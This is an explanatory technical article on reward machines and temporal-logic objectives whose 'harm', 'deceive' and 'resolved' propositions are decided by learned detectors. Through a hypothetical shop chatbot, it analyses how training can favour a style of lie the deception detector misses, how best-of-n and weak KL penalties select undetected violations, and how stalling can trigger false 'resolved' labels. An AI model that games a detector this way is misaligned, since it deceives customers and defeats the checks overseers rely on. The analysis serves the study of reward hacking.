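# Optimizing Against Learned Harm and Deception Detectors in Reward Machines and Temporal-Logic Objectives

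## Specifications whose propositions are decided by learned models

A reward machine is a small finite-state machine that rewards a learning agent according to what has happened so far in a task. Temporal-logic formulas do a similar job in a more compact notation, specifying what must always hold, what must eventually happen, and in what order. Both are built from yes-or-no statements about the world, such as "the robot is at the office" or "the payment has cleared". In most published work, a few lines of code determine whether such a statement is true. No such code exists for "harm occurred" or "the agent deceived the user", so developers use a trained classifier or a language model acting as judge. The agent can then get its reward either by doing what the specification requires or by behaving in ways that the classifier or judge gets wrong.

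### Rewards, propositions and machines

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. At each step, an agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, often with later rewards reduced by a discount factor γ (at most 1). Over many episodes, training changes the policy to increase the expected return. In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) point out that someone has to program the rewards, even for an agent in the real world.

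A reward that depends only on the current state cannot take earlier events into account. In an example grid world from Toro Icarte and colleagues, a robot should pick up coffee and carry it to an office without breaking any decorations. Reaching the office should earn a reward only if the robot picked up coffee earlier, but its position doesn't show whether it did. A reward machine adds the memory needed to keep track of this.

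The machine's input is a set of atomic propositions, the basic yes-or-no statements from which a specification is built. A labelling function L: S × A × S → 2^P provides this input by mapping each step of experience (the state before, the action, the state after) to the propositions that hold. Here S is the set of states, A the set of actions, P the set of propositions and 2^P the set of all subsets of P.

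The machine itself is a tuple ⟨U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩. U is a finite set of machine states, u₀ the initial one and F a set of terminal states. The transition function δᵤ takes the current machine state and the set of true propositions and returns the next machine state. The reward function δᵣ takes the same two inputs and returns a number. (Toro Icarte and colleagues call this a simple reward machine; in their general version δᵣ returns a whole reward function over environment states and actions.)

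For the coffee task, the machine starts in u₀ and moves to u₁ when "coffee" becomes true. If "office" becomes true in u₁ without "decoration", the episode ends with a reward of 1. If "decoration" becomes true in either state, the episode ends with a reward of 0. The machine state records the relevant history, so ordinary learning algorithms work on the pair of environment state and machine state. Reward machines can express sequences, loops, conditions and prohibitions, but they cannot count without limit because their memory is finite.

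### Always, eventually, until

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, adds operators about time to "and", "or" and "not". *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) writes them as plain letters:

- G a ("always"): a is true now and at every later step.
- F a ("eventually"): a is true now or at some later step.
- a U b ("until"): b becomes true at some step, and a is true at every step before that.

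"Until" is enough to define the other two. F a means "true U a", and G a means "not F(not a)".

*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service rule that a product must not be shipped until after payment is confirmed. One translation, (not ship) U paid, is slightly too strong because it also requires that the payment eventually arrive. If the customer never paid, the shop would violate the formula even if it had shipped nothing. Small mismatches like this are common when people translate rules into logic, and they exist before any classifier is involved.

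The logic defines truth over infinite sequences, but only finitely many steps have happened at any moment. Alamdari and colleagues therefore use three verdicts: satisfied, violated, and not yet decided. One harmful act permanently violates G(not harm), but no number of harmless steps can permanently satisfy it, since harm might still come. F(resolved) is permanently satisfied once resolution occurs, but no number of unresolved steps can permanently violate it. Training episodes avoid this difficulty because they end, and G(not harm) is true of an episode that ended without harm. *Do It for HER* (2026) equates the automaton generated by such a finite-trace formula with a simple reward machine whose reward is binary, so a developer can write the formula and train on the machine.

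### A customer-service agent

Take a language model that handles complaints for an online shop, with this specification:

G(not harm) and G(not deceive) and F(resolved)

The agent must never harm or deceive the customer, and must eventually resolve the complaint. Each step is a message from the agent and the customer's reply, and the conversation closes at the first step where "resolved" is true.

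The matching reward machine has three states: working, accepted and rejected. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, use the same division, with an accepting state for success and a rejecting state for failure that the agent cannot undo. From "working" there are three moves:

- If "harm" or "deceive" is true, go to "rejected" and pay 0, even if "resolved" is true at the same step.
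- If "resolved" is true and neither of the others is, go to "accepted" and pay 1.
- If all three are false, stay in "working" and pay 0.

A conversation that runs out of time in "working" also earns 0, because the complaint never reached a resolution.

Suppose a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The agent asks for the order number. No proposition is true, so the label is the empty set and the machine stays in "working". The agent then correctly explains that a refund takes five days, and the label is again the empty set. At the third step, the agent issues the refund and the customer confirms it. The label is {resolved}, the machine moves to "accepted", and the undiscounted return is 1.

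Suppose that in the second step the agent instead falsely tells the customer that the shop never refunds kettles, and offers a small voucher. The label is {deceive}, so the machine moves to "rejected" and the episode is worth 0, even if the customer takes the voucher and leaves satisfied.

### Why a simulator cannot supply "harm" or "deceive"

Classical work on reward machines assumed that a correct labelling function was available, which was reasonable in the settings it studied. In the grid world, for example, "coffee" is true when the robot's coordinates match those of the coffee station. Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) report in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* that nearly all deep reinforcement learning with formal languages has relied on labelling functions like this one, which researchers write by hand from the simulator. With correct labels, some of the learning methods of Toro Icarte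 and colleagues provably converge to an optimal policy in small environments, but their concluding remarks call perfect event detectors "unrealistic" for many real problems. One reason, according to Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026) in *RM-VLM*, is that labelling functions often need the environment's internal state, which an agent working from camera images may be unable to access.

Harm depends on what would have happened otherwise, unlike "the drawer is open", which a better camera would help to decide. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) illustrates this with a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. A mild drug cures 60 percent of patients and does nothing for the rest, while a risky drug cures 80 percent and kills the other 20 percent. Half of the people the risky drug kills, or a tenth of all patients, would have recovered without it. The mild drug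 kills no one, but 80 percent of patients survive with either drug, so survival rates alone cannot distinguish the two.

Richens and colleagues define harm as the loss in utility relative to a default action. They argue that any definition based only on what actually happened violates basic intuitions in some cases. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) also builds on causal models, but includes a default utility. Both definitions require someone to choose a baseline, which a chat log does not contain.

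Detecting deception also requires judging beliefs and intentions. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) uses a definition in which an agent deceives a target about a statement if the agent intentionally causes the target's decision, the target falsely believes the statement, and the agent does not believe it. The paper defines belief by behaviour, so the target believes the statement if it acts as though it had observed the statement to be true, and would have acted differently on observing it to be false. Sahbane and colleagues can check these conditions exactly, but only in one-step games small enough for a program to go through every possible setting. They warn that the check might become intractable in larger problems.

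Not everyone accepts that definition. *AI Deception* (2025) leaves out intention and counts a signal as deceptive if it systematically induces false beliefs that change the receiver's actions in the sender's favour. A support model that keeps overstating how hard refunds are to get, with no identifiable intention, could be deceptive by this definition but honest by one that requires intention.

Developers therefore use learned detectors to estimate whether a proposition is true. A text classifier can score each message for harm. A probe, which is a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input, can flag signs of lying that the text does not show. A language-model judge can take the conversation and a written definition and return yes or no. Alamdari and colleagues count such detectors as labelling functions and let the function take the whole history as input, since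 one message often contains too little information.

Some propositions in the same specification may still be easy to evaluate. *MENTOR* (2026), a system of temporal rules for language-model agents that use software tools, evaluates some propositions from the proposed tool call and recorded history, but must extract other information from natural language. In the shop example, a payment log is enough to check whether a refund went out, but not whether the agent was honest about it.

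Temporal logic is worth keeping even when the labels are uncertain. Alamdari and colleagues compared two ways of finding rule violations in the logs of agents acting in three simulated environments. In one, a language model judged the whole log. In the other, a language model only labelled events, and a program applied the temporal logic. Labelling was more accurate, and small models used as labellers outperformed the largest models used as judges. The program makes no mistakes when the labels are correct, so the remaining errors come from the labellers. However, the agents had not been trained against the labellers, which may be less accurate on agents that have.

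### Perceived and actual return

The true labelling function, L*, takes what happened and returns the propositions that actually hold. The detectors compute a learned labelling function, L-hat, in its place. Li and colleagues introduce this pair for visual propositions, assuming that L* exists but that the agent cannot observe it. Assuming that L* exists is a stronger assumption for "harm" and "deceive", because L* is fixed only once somebody has chosen a definition and a baseline.

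Each labelling function gives a policy π its own expected return. Write h_t for the history up to step t, and let û and u* be the machine states that result from feeding the machine with L-hat and with L*:

$$\text{perceived return} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t-1}\,\delta_r\big(\hat{u}_{t-1},\hat{L}(h_t)\big)\Big]$$

$$\text{actual return} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t-1}\,\delta_r\big(u^*_{t-1},L^*(h_t)\big)\Big]$$

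Both lines use the same conversations and the same machine, but different labels. In the shop example, without discounting, the actual return is the probability that a conversation meets the specification, and the perceived return is the probability that it does so according to the detectors. If the deception detector misses the lie about kettle refunds and the resolution detector classifies the voucher as a solution, that conversation has a perceived return of 1 and an actual return of 0.

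When the reward comes from the detectors, training raises the perceived return, and the policy learns the specification as evaluated with L-hat. This makes training vulnerable to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good one once it becomes a target.

### Three uses of a detector

Whether a detector's mistakes can teach an agent anything depends on where L-hat enters. Three arrangements are easy to confuse.

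L-hat may serve only as the policy's memory. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, study agents that receive true rewards during training, computed from L*, but must infer which state the reward machine is in. In one example, a mining robot that cannot reliably tell gold from iron pyrite assigns a 60 percent chance of gold to a cell that holds only pyrite. If it digs there, assumes success and drives to the depot, it earns nothing, so it learns to dig elsewhere. Li and colleagues prove that replacing one noisy model with another leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged, although a good model can make that behaviour easier to learn. The shop would be in this position if careful human reviewers scored every training conversation correctly and the agent used detectors only to track the reward machine's state.

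When L-hat produces the reward itself, a detector error can change which behaviour is optimal, and training reinforces any mistake that increases the reward. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* uses L* to label a fixed set of recorded episodes and trains a classifier on those labels. The classifier then supplies the reward during reinforcement learning, so the agents never receive a true reward. L* is used again to score the resulting policy. *RM-VLM* also computes its rewards from learned labels, which come from a vision-language model, a model that takes both images and text. It weighs the labels by estimated error rates, which reduces the effect of mistakes.

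A detector may also only monitor. The basic system of Alamdari and colleagues labels an agent's outputs, updates the formula and reports a verdict. They prove that its "satisfied" and "violated" verdicts are final and correct if the labelling function is perfect. With an imperfect one, the monitor misses violations or raises false alarms, but the agent's policy does not change in response. One extension samples five candidate outputs and keeps the one with the fewest predicted violations, which selects for outputs that the detector passes. If the shop's developers used the monitor's reports to pick training conversations or to choose which version of the model to keep, the detector would again be shaping the agent, even though it is not part of any reward function.

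## How detector errors turn into rewards

Developers normally test a detector on labelled examples held out from its training data. Those examples come from people, older models or the agent before its own training, so a high score shows how well the detector handles behaviour from those sources. The agent's reward depends on how well the detector handles the behaviour the agent learns during training, which can be very different.

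### False accepts and false rejects

In the shop example, the perceived and actual returns are the probabilities that a conversation passes according to L-hat and according to L*. A conversation can separate the two in only two ways. In a false accept, the detectors' labels lead to "accepted" but the true labels do not. In a false reject, the true labels lead to "accepted" but the detectors' labels do not. Every other conversation adds the same amount to both returns, which leaves

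$$\text{perceived return}(\pi)-\text{actual return}(\pi)=P_\pi(\text{false accept})-P_\pi(\text{false reject})$$

Both probabilities are taken over the conversations that the policy π produces, so they change whenever π changes, even if the detector doesn't. They can also cancel. For example, a policy with 20 percent false accepts and 20 percent false rejects has a gap of zero, and its average reward looks correct.

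A deception detector that misses a lie makes a false negative, which can lead to a false accept of the whole conversation. But researchers who study verifiers, the programs or models that check a language model's answers during training, call a wrongly accepted answer a false positive.

### One style of reply that the detector misses

Suppose honest replies resolve 70 percent of complaints and misleading replies resolve 95 percent, because persuading a customer that no refund is available is easier than arranging one. The deception detector catches 95 percent of misleading replies on average but only 10 percent of those in one style. For simplicity, assume that the resolution detector is always right, that honest replies never trigger a false alarm, and that detection doesn't depend on whether the customer is satisfied.

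| Behaviour | Perceived return | Perceived return with a penalty of 1 for detection | Actual return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest service | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Misleading replies, average style | 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 | −0.9025 | 0 |
| Misleading replies, missed style | 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855 | 0.755 | 0 |

Lying would score far worse than honesty if the detector caught every style of lie at its average rate. But the agent can choose the style that the detector misses. An honest policy that switches to this style raises its perceived return from 0.70 to 0.855, while its actual return falls to zero.

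The test set would barely reveal the problem. Suppose the detector catches 95 percent of misleading test replies overall, but only 10 percent of those in the missed style, which make up one in a hundred. Catching every reply in that style would raise the overall rate to only 95.9 percent. After training, nearly all the misleading replies could be in the missed style, and the same detector would then catch about 10 percent of them.

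A penalty for detection has a limited effect because the agent rarely incurs it. With a penalty of c, the missed style earns 0.855 − 0.1c, which drops below 0.70 only when c exceeds 1.55. False alarms raise this threshold. If the detector wrongly flags a share f of honest conversations, honest service earns 0.7(1 − f) − cf, and c must exceed (0.155 + 0.7f)/(0.1 − f). That is about 2.1 for a 2 percent false-alarm rate and 3.8 for 5 percent. At 10 percent, the detector flags honest conversations as often as the missed style, and no penalty is large enough.

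### Random errors and errors with a pattern

A much less accurate detector can be a safer objective. Suppose the overall verdict is wrong 20 percent of the time, at random, whatever the agent does. Honest service then has a perceived return of 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62, well above the 0.20 for every style of misleading reply.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, give the general formula. Let ρ⁺ be the chance of accepting a failure and ρ⁻ the chance of rejecting a success. If the errors depend on nothing except whether the response is truly correct, then

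$$\text{perceived return}=\rho^{+}+J\times\text{actual return},\qquad J=1-\rho^{+}-\rho^{-}$$

As long as J is positive, the two returns rank all policies identically. Training gets a weaker signal but still points the right way.

Experiments mostly match the formula's predictions. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), raising both random error rates from 5 to 30 percent lowered a coding model's peak unit-test reward from 0.892 to 0.869, in runs with a single random seed. Gupta and Joshi report that one model trained with flipped rewards on 40 percent of its questions scored 72 percent on a mathematics benchmark, against 76 percent with clean rewards. Another model collapsed at 30 percent, where the formula predicts only slower learning.

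Errors with a pattern have a different effect because the policy can learn to produce the pattern. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained language models to add decimal numbers, a task with an exact checker, and deliberately introduced errors into a copy of that checker. When the copy accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", the model learned to open with it and improved only up to a plateau. When the trigger was "python", the model gradually began writing imitation code with a made-up result. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3 percent for "Certainly" and 0.6 percent for "python", compared with 85.6 percent with the clean checker.

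Egashira and colleagues also ran a test that bears directly on held-out accuracy. They made the checker accept answers that were close to the correct one, and the share of wrong answers it accepted rose to nearly 100 percent within about 50 training steps. They then halved the range of accepted wrong answers by keeping only those on one side of the correct value. This lowered the checker's initial error rate, but the trained models did worse.

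How often a pattern appears at the start also matters, as does whether it tends to accompany correct work. Rare patterns that accompanied wrong answers generally faded before the model could exploit them. So the missed style in the shop isn't certain to take over, because the agent has to produce it often enough for training to reinforce it. Systematic false rejects did less damage than false accepts. When the checker rejected every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese, and its accuracy recovered after a delay.

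Egashira and colleagues chose these errors themselves, and errors in a working detector may be harder to exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) draws this distinction and studies the false positives already present in a deployed set of code tests. Gupta and Joshi report such a case, in which leaky tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but left accuracy on held-out problems almost unchanged.

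There is also direct evidence that error rates change with the policy. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that rejected a falling share of wrong answers, from 68 to 17 percent, as the model producing them became stronger. Reward models score responses to predict human preferences, and *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between their accuracy and the quality of the policies trained on them.

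### How selection finds a rare mistake

The simplest way to optimize against a detector is best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose each response has a 0.001 probability of being a violation the detector misses, and such violations score higher than anything else. Best-of-n then selects a violation whenever at least one appears, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ. With no change in the detector's accuracy, that probability rises from 9.5 percent at n = 100 to 63 percent at n = 1,000 and 99.3 percent at n = 5,000.

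This calculation needs a detector that gives graded scores. With strict yes-or-no verdicts, the violation only ties with honest successes, and the system has to choose among them. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses a selector that picks at random among the accepted candidates. Let a be the probability that a sample is both correct and accepted, and s the probability that it is accepted at all. The chance of ending up with a correct answer is then

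$$\frac{a}{s}\,\big(1-(1-s)^n\big)$$

More samples make it more likely that something passes but never raise the ratio a/s. For an easy complaint, where 70 percent of samples are honest successes and 0.1 percent are undetected violations, the ceiling is 99.9 percent. For a hard complaint, where 0.1 percent might be honest successes and 1 percent undetected violations, the ceiling is 9 percent. Violations therefore concentrate in the cases that honest service can rarely resolve.

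In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found this ceiling in code generation, and no amount of resampling could remove it. Weaker models also had more false positives, and when wrong programs carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

### What a KL budget allows

Reinforcement learning can move a policy much further than picking among its samples can. Developers often measure the distance with the KL divergence, which is the average, over the trained policy's conversations, of the logarithm of how much more likely each conversation has become:

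$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}\right]$$

Here π₀ is the starting policy, and natural logarithms give the result in nats. Capping the divergence at a budget D limits how common undetected violations can become. Let q be their probability under the starting policy and p their probability under the trained one. Sorting all conversations into just two groups, undetected violations and everything else, cannot increase the divergence, so

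$$D\;\ge\;p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

The right-hand side equals p ln(1/q) + (1 − p) ln(1/(1 − q)) − H(p), where H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event and never exceeds ln 2. The middle term cannot be negative. Dropping it and replacing H(p) with ln 2 gives

$$p\;\le\;\frac{D+\ln 2}{\ln(1/q)}$$

For a violation that starts at one in a million and a budget of 5 nats, the limit is (5 + 0.69)/13.8, or about 0.41. Solving the original inequality numerically also gives 0.41, so a policy could reach that limit. Keeping the same violation below 1 percent would require a budget of about 0.08 nats, which leaves little room to learn anything else.

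Best-of-n sampling with n = 400 also uses about 5 nats by the usual formula, ln n − (n − 1)/n. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that this formula is accurate when n is small compared with the number of possible responses. But 400 samples can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to at most 400 in a million, roughly a thousandth of what the KL limit permits. KL alone is therefore a poor measure of how thoroughly training has exploited a detector.

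Developers often penalize divergence instead of capping it, by subtracting λ times the KL divergence from the reward. *SAGE* (2026) gives the resulting optimum, in which each outcome's starting probability is multiplied by exp(reward/λ) and then rescaled. If the choice between honest service and the missed style is a single decision with expected rewards of 0.70 and 0.855, the odds of the missed style grow by a factor of exp(0.155/λ). At λ = 0.1 the factor is 4.7, so a style with a starting probability of one in a million stays negligible. At λ = 0.01 the factor is 5.4 million, and the optimal policy misleads customers 84 percent of the time.

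*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) points out that under any finite KL budget, an outcome with zero probability under the starting policy keeps zero probability. But language models give almost no text a probability of exactly zero. The paper also proves that, for an idealized starting policy that imitates people, the safe KL budget grows extremely slowly with the amount of training data.

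### Four ways a proxy fails

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that can make a proxy diverge from a goal. All four can occur with detectors, often together.

The regressional variant comes from noise. If an honesty score equals true honesty plus random error, the highest-scoring conversations tend to be honest ones whose error also happened to raise their score, so they are less honest than the score suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable for any inexact measure, but it's fairly mild, because a higher score still means more honesty on average.

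Extremal failures are worse. Selection moves behaviour into a region where the old relationship between the detector's score and actual harm or deception no longer holds, either because the detector learned too simple a rule or because the relationship itself is different there. For example, a deception detector trained on short, clumsy lies may work well on the agent's early replies but fail on later ones that are long and technically worded, which were rare in its training data.

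In the causal variant, an intervention changes the proxy without changing the goal. If honest support replies usually cite the shop's refund policy, a detector could learn to treat citations as a sign of honesty. An agent trained to add a citation to every reply would then raise its score without correcting any of its false statements.

The adversarial variant needs a second party with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant's best-known case is the cobra effect, named after a probably legendary bounty on dead cobras in colonial India. The bounty gave people an incentive to breed cobras, a source the authorities had not considered. A detector used as a reward also gives the agent an incentive, and training may lead it to get clean verdicts in ways the developers never thought about.

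### Can a proxy be impossible to exploit?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when optimizing a proxy can never do harm. They call two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two functions. If no such pair exists, the functions are unhackable. The shop's perceived and actual returns are hackable, since they rank honest service and the missed style in opposite orders.

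Their example is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it gives a clean attic more reward than a clean bedroom and kitchen together. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable in this example, because it may give one clean room the same reward as two, but never more.

This second proxy works because the robot has only eight possible policies, one for each combination of rooms. Skalse and colleagues prove that no such proxy exists once the set of policies includes some policy together with all small variations of it. Two reward functions are then unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. This is because a policy's expected return is a linear function of how often it visits each state and takes each action. If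 two linear functions increase in different directions, some small step raises one and lowers the other.

The theorem still applies when the policies are restricted to those with a nearly optimal proxy return, or to those that are nearly deterministic, because both sets contain small variations of their members. For a finite set of policies that differ in their visits, however, there is always a non-trivial unhackable proxy that is not equivalent to the true reward.

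For detectors, the theorem mainly rules out proofs that a reward is unhackable when detector errors change the ranking of policies. Under the theorem's conditions, any such error creates a hackable pair of policies. Purely random errors with positive J don't, because they preserve the ranking. But the hackable pair may be two poor policies that training never visits, and the loss between them may be tiny. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking".

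*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the same linear picture to explain why optimizing a proxy often helps at first. The possible visit frequencies form a many-sided solid. Training initially moves through it in a direction that improves both the proxy return and the true return, then reaches a face and has to continue along it. On that face, the direction that raises the proxy return may lower the true return, so stopping early can preserve the gains.

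### Measuring over-optimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, first measured this rise and fall systematically. Human labels were too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the human judge. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and smaller proxy models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from those labels. Gao and colleagues then optimized a language model against each proxy and checked the results with the large "gold" model. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found

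$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

where R is the gain in gold score, and α and β are constants fitted separately for each method. The best-of-n gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and is gone by d = α/β. Under reinforcement learning, the peak comes at d = exp(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues had chosen the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it went on to predict the results at n = 60,000.

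Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. A KL penalty mostly acted like early stopping, though this result may be sensitive to training settings. Regressional error with normally distributed noise cannot explain the curves, because the gold score would then keep rising with the proxy score.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the result to methods that train directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. It fits the reinforcement-learning formula to these methods, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score.

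The most recent version comes from Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They asked how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support, and found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL budget. They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of up to 4 billion parameters and best-of-n sampling up to n = 8,192. The formula explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation when the labels were noiseless. Its practical message is discouraging: going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only about 40 percent. Once K passes log M, further optimization brings no more gain and risks a loss. Aouad and colleagues simulated KL-penalized training by reweighting fixed samples, and left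 tests with actual policy training to future work.

A proxy can also fail without first improving the true reward. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal reasoning model on a proxy reward based on surface features of its answers. The proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study the extreme case of an agent that perfectly maximizes a fixed proxy based on outcomes. They prove that under certain conditions the result is catastrophic unless the proxy contains an impractically large amount of information about what the designer wants. One condition is that most outcomes are worth far less than the present situation, which fits a superintelligent agent acting freely in the world better than it fits a shop's chatbot. In the same model, an agent with suitably limited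 capability is both safe and useful.

### Heavy tails and yes-or-no labels

The damage from optimization can also depend on how large a detector's errors get. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, meaning how often very large discrepancies occur. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarizes the result as three regimes, in which optimization is useful when the goal has a heavier tail than the discrepancy, then becomes useless and finally harmful as the discrepancy's tail grows heavier.

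*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) applies this idea to KL penalties. The proxy reward is U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. The paper proves that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

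A policy can give rewards above a very large threshold t a total probability of about c/t, which raises the average reward by roughly c. The KL divergence is then about c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which those rewards have become more likely. In a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as t increases. The policy behaves normally almost all the time and very occasionally produces a response with an enormous erroneous score. If V is light-tailed, its average barely changes. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

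They also prove that if X and V are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the true value of the optimal policy grows without bound as the KL penalty weakens. However, they doubt that independence holds in practice. Their measurements of two open reward models were mostly consistent with light tails. A direct search for high-scoring text found only modest rewards on extremely improbable strings. Producing the best of these strings 1 percent of the time would have added over 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03.

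A pass-or-fail specification cannot have heavy-tailed error. The perceived and actual rewards of a conversation are both 0 or 1, so the error is −1, 0 or 1, and no single conversation can have an error large enough to outweigh thousands of ordinary ones. To raise its average perceived reward by 0.4 through undetected violations, the policy has to commit them in at least 40 percent of conversations. The earlier limit on p describes the KL divergence this requires. Kwa and colleagues likewise note that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart.

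The detector's errors are bounded, but so is the true value. An error of 1 is small compared with the scores that concern Kwa and colleagues, yet it equals the entire value of a successful conversation. Their reassuring theorem does not apply here because it requires a true value with no upper limit, and a perceived return of 1 can accompany an actual return of 0. Even with yes-or-no labels, some strategies that sometimes pass are more attractive than others, because customers react unpredictably and strategies differ in how often they pass. The style the detector misses passes more often than honest service and so beats it by 0.155.

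The bound also depends on which detector output the developers reward. If they reward a detector's log-odds instead of its verdict, the score has no fixed maximum, and training can favour one accepted conversation over another. A reward machine that gives up to 1 at every step for T steps can give as much as T in undeserved reward in a single episode, and the temporal operators in a formula determine at how many of those steps a detector error can produce reward.

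## Which errors pay under each temporal operator

The shop's agent can collect a reward it did not earn if the deception detector misses a lie, but it can only lose if the detector mistakes an honest message for a lie. The reverse holds for "resolved", where the agent gains if the detector reports a resolution that never happened and loses if it misses a real one. A proposition's place in the formula determines which kind of error benefits the agent, and the temporal operator around it determines how many such errors the agent needs.

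### Polarity

Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010), in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, call an occurrence of a proposition positive if it stands under an even number of negations, and negative otherwise. Implication hides a negation, because "if p then q" means "(not p) or q". The easiest way to count is to push every "not" inwards until it stands directly in front of a proposition:

- not (a and b) becomes (not a) or (not b).
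- not (a or b) becomes (not a) and (not b).
- not F a becomes G(not a).
- not G a becomes F(not a).

A proposition that still has a "not" in front of it is negative.

When all occurrences of a proposition have the same polarity, the formula is monotone in it. Making a positive proposition true at more steps can turn the formula from false to true but never from true to false, and the reverse holds for a negative proposition. Suppose a conversation violates the formula, and the detectors' only mistakes are false negatives on positive propositions and false positives on negative ones. By monotonicity, the formula stays false. So however the detectors work, a false accept requires at least one false positive on a positive proposition or one false negative on a negative one.

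In the objective G(not harm) and G(not deceive) and F(resolved), the agent benefits from false negatives on "harm" and "deceive", which are negated, and from false positives on "resolved", which is not. A false positive on "harm" never benefits the agent, but it gives the agent a reason to avoid whatever triggers it, including harmless subjects that customers need to discuss.

Some specifications use the same proposition both positively and negatively. Suppose the shop wants the agent to offer a refund, F(offer), and wants every offer honoured, G(offer → F paid). "Offer" is positive in the first clause and negative in the second, so false positives and false negatives can both benefit the agent. Moving the detector's threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

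*Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) computes such a trade-off for a simulated car that should stop beside a sidewalk only if a pedestrian is there. Tuning the classifier to detect more pedestrians made the car more likely to stop both when a pedestrian was there and when nobody was. No setting was best for both requirements. The errors there cause a controller to act wrongly instead of producing reward, but the conflict over the threshold is the same.

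### Counting the errors

The table gives what a false accept requires when a conversation really violates the clause.

| Clause | Errors needed for a false accept |
|---|---|
| F(p) | One false positive on p, at any step |
| G(not h) | A false negative on h at every step where h holds |
| G(p) | A false positive on p at every step where p fails |
| (not a) U b | A false positive on b no later than the first noticed a; or, if b does come, a false negative on a at every earlier step where a holds |
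| G(p → F q) | For every unanswered p, a false negative on p or a false positive on q at that step or later |

F(p) is the easiest operator to satisfy through detector error, because one false positive is enough. If a detector wrongly reports p with probability f at each step, independently, the chance of at least one false positive in n steps is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1 percent, that chance is 63 percent over 100 steps and 70 percent over 120. (The rates in this and the following calculations are invented for illustration.) At 120 steps, an agent that only keeps the customer talking would therefore pass as often as honest service did in the earlier example. Discounting limits the value of stalling to f/(1 − γ(1 − f)), which at the same error rate is 0.50 for γ = 0.99 and 0.09 for γ = 0.9, but a low γ also reduces the value of honest cases that take long to resolve.

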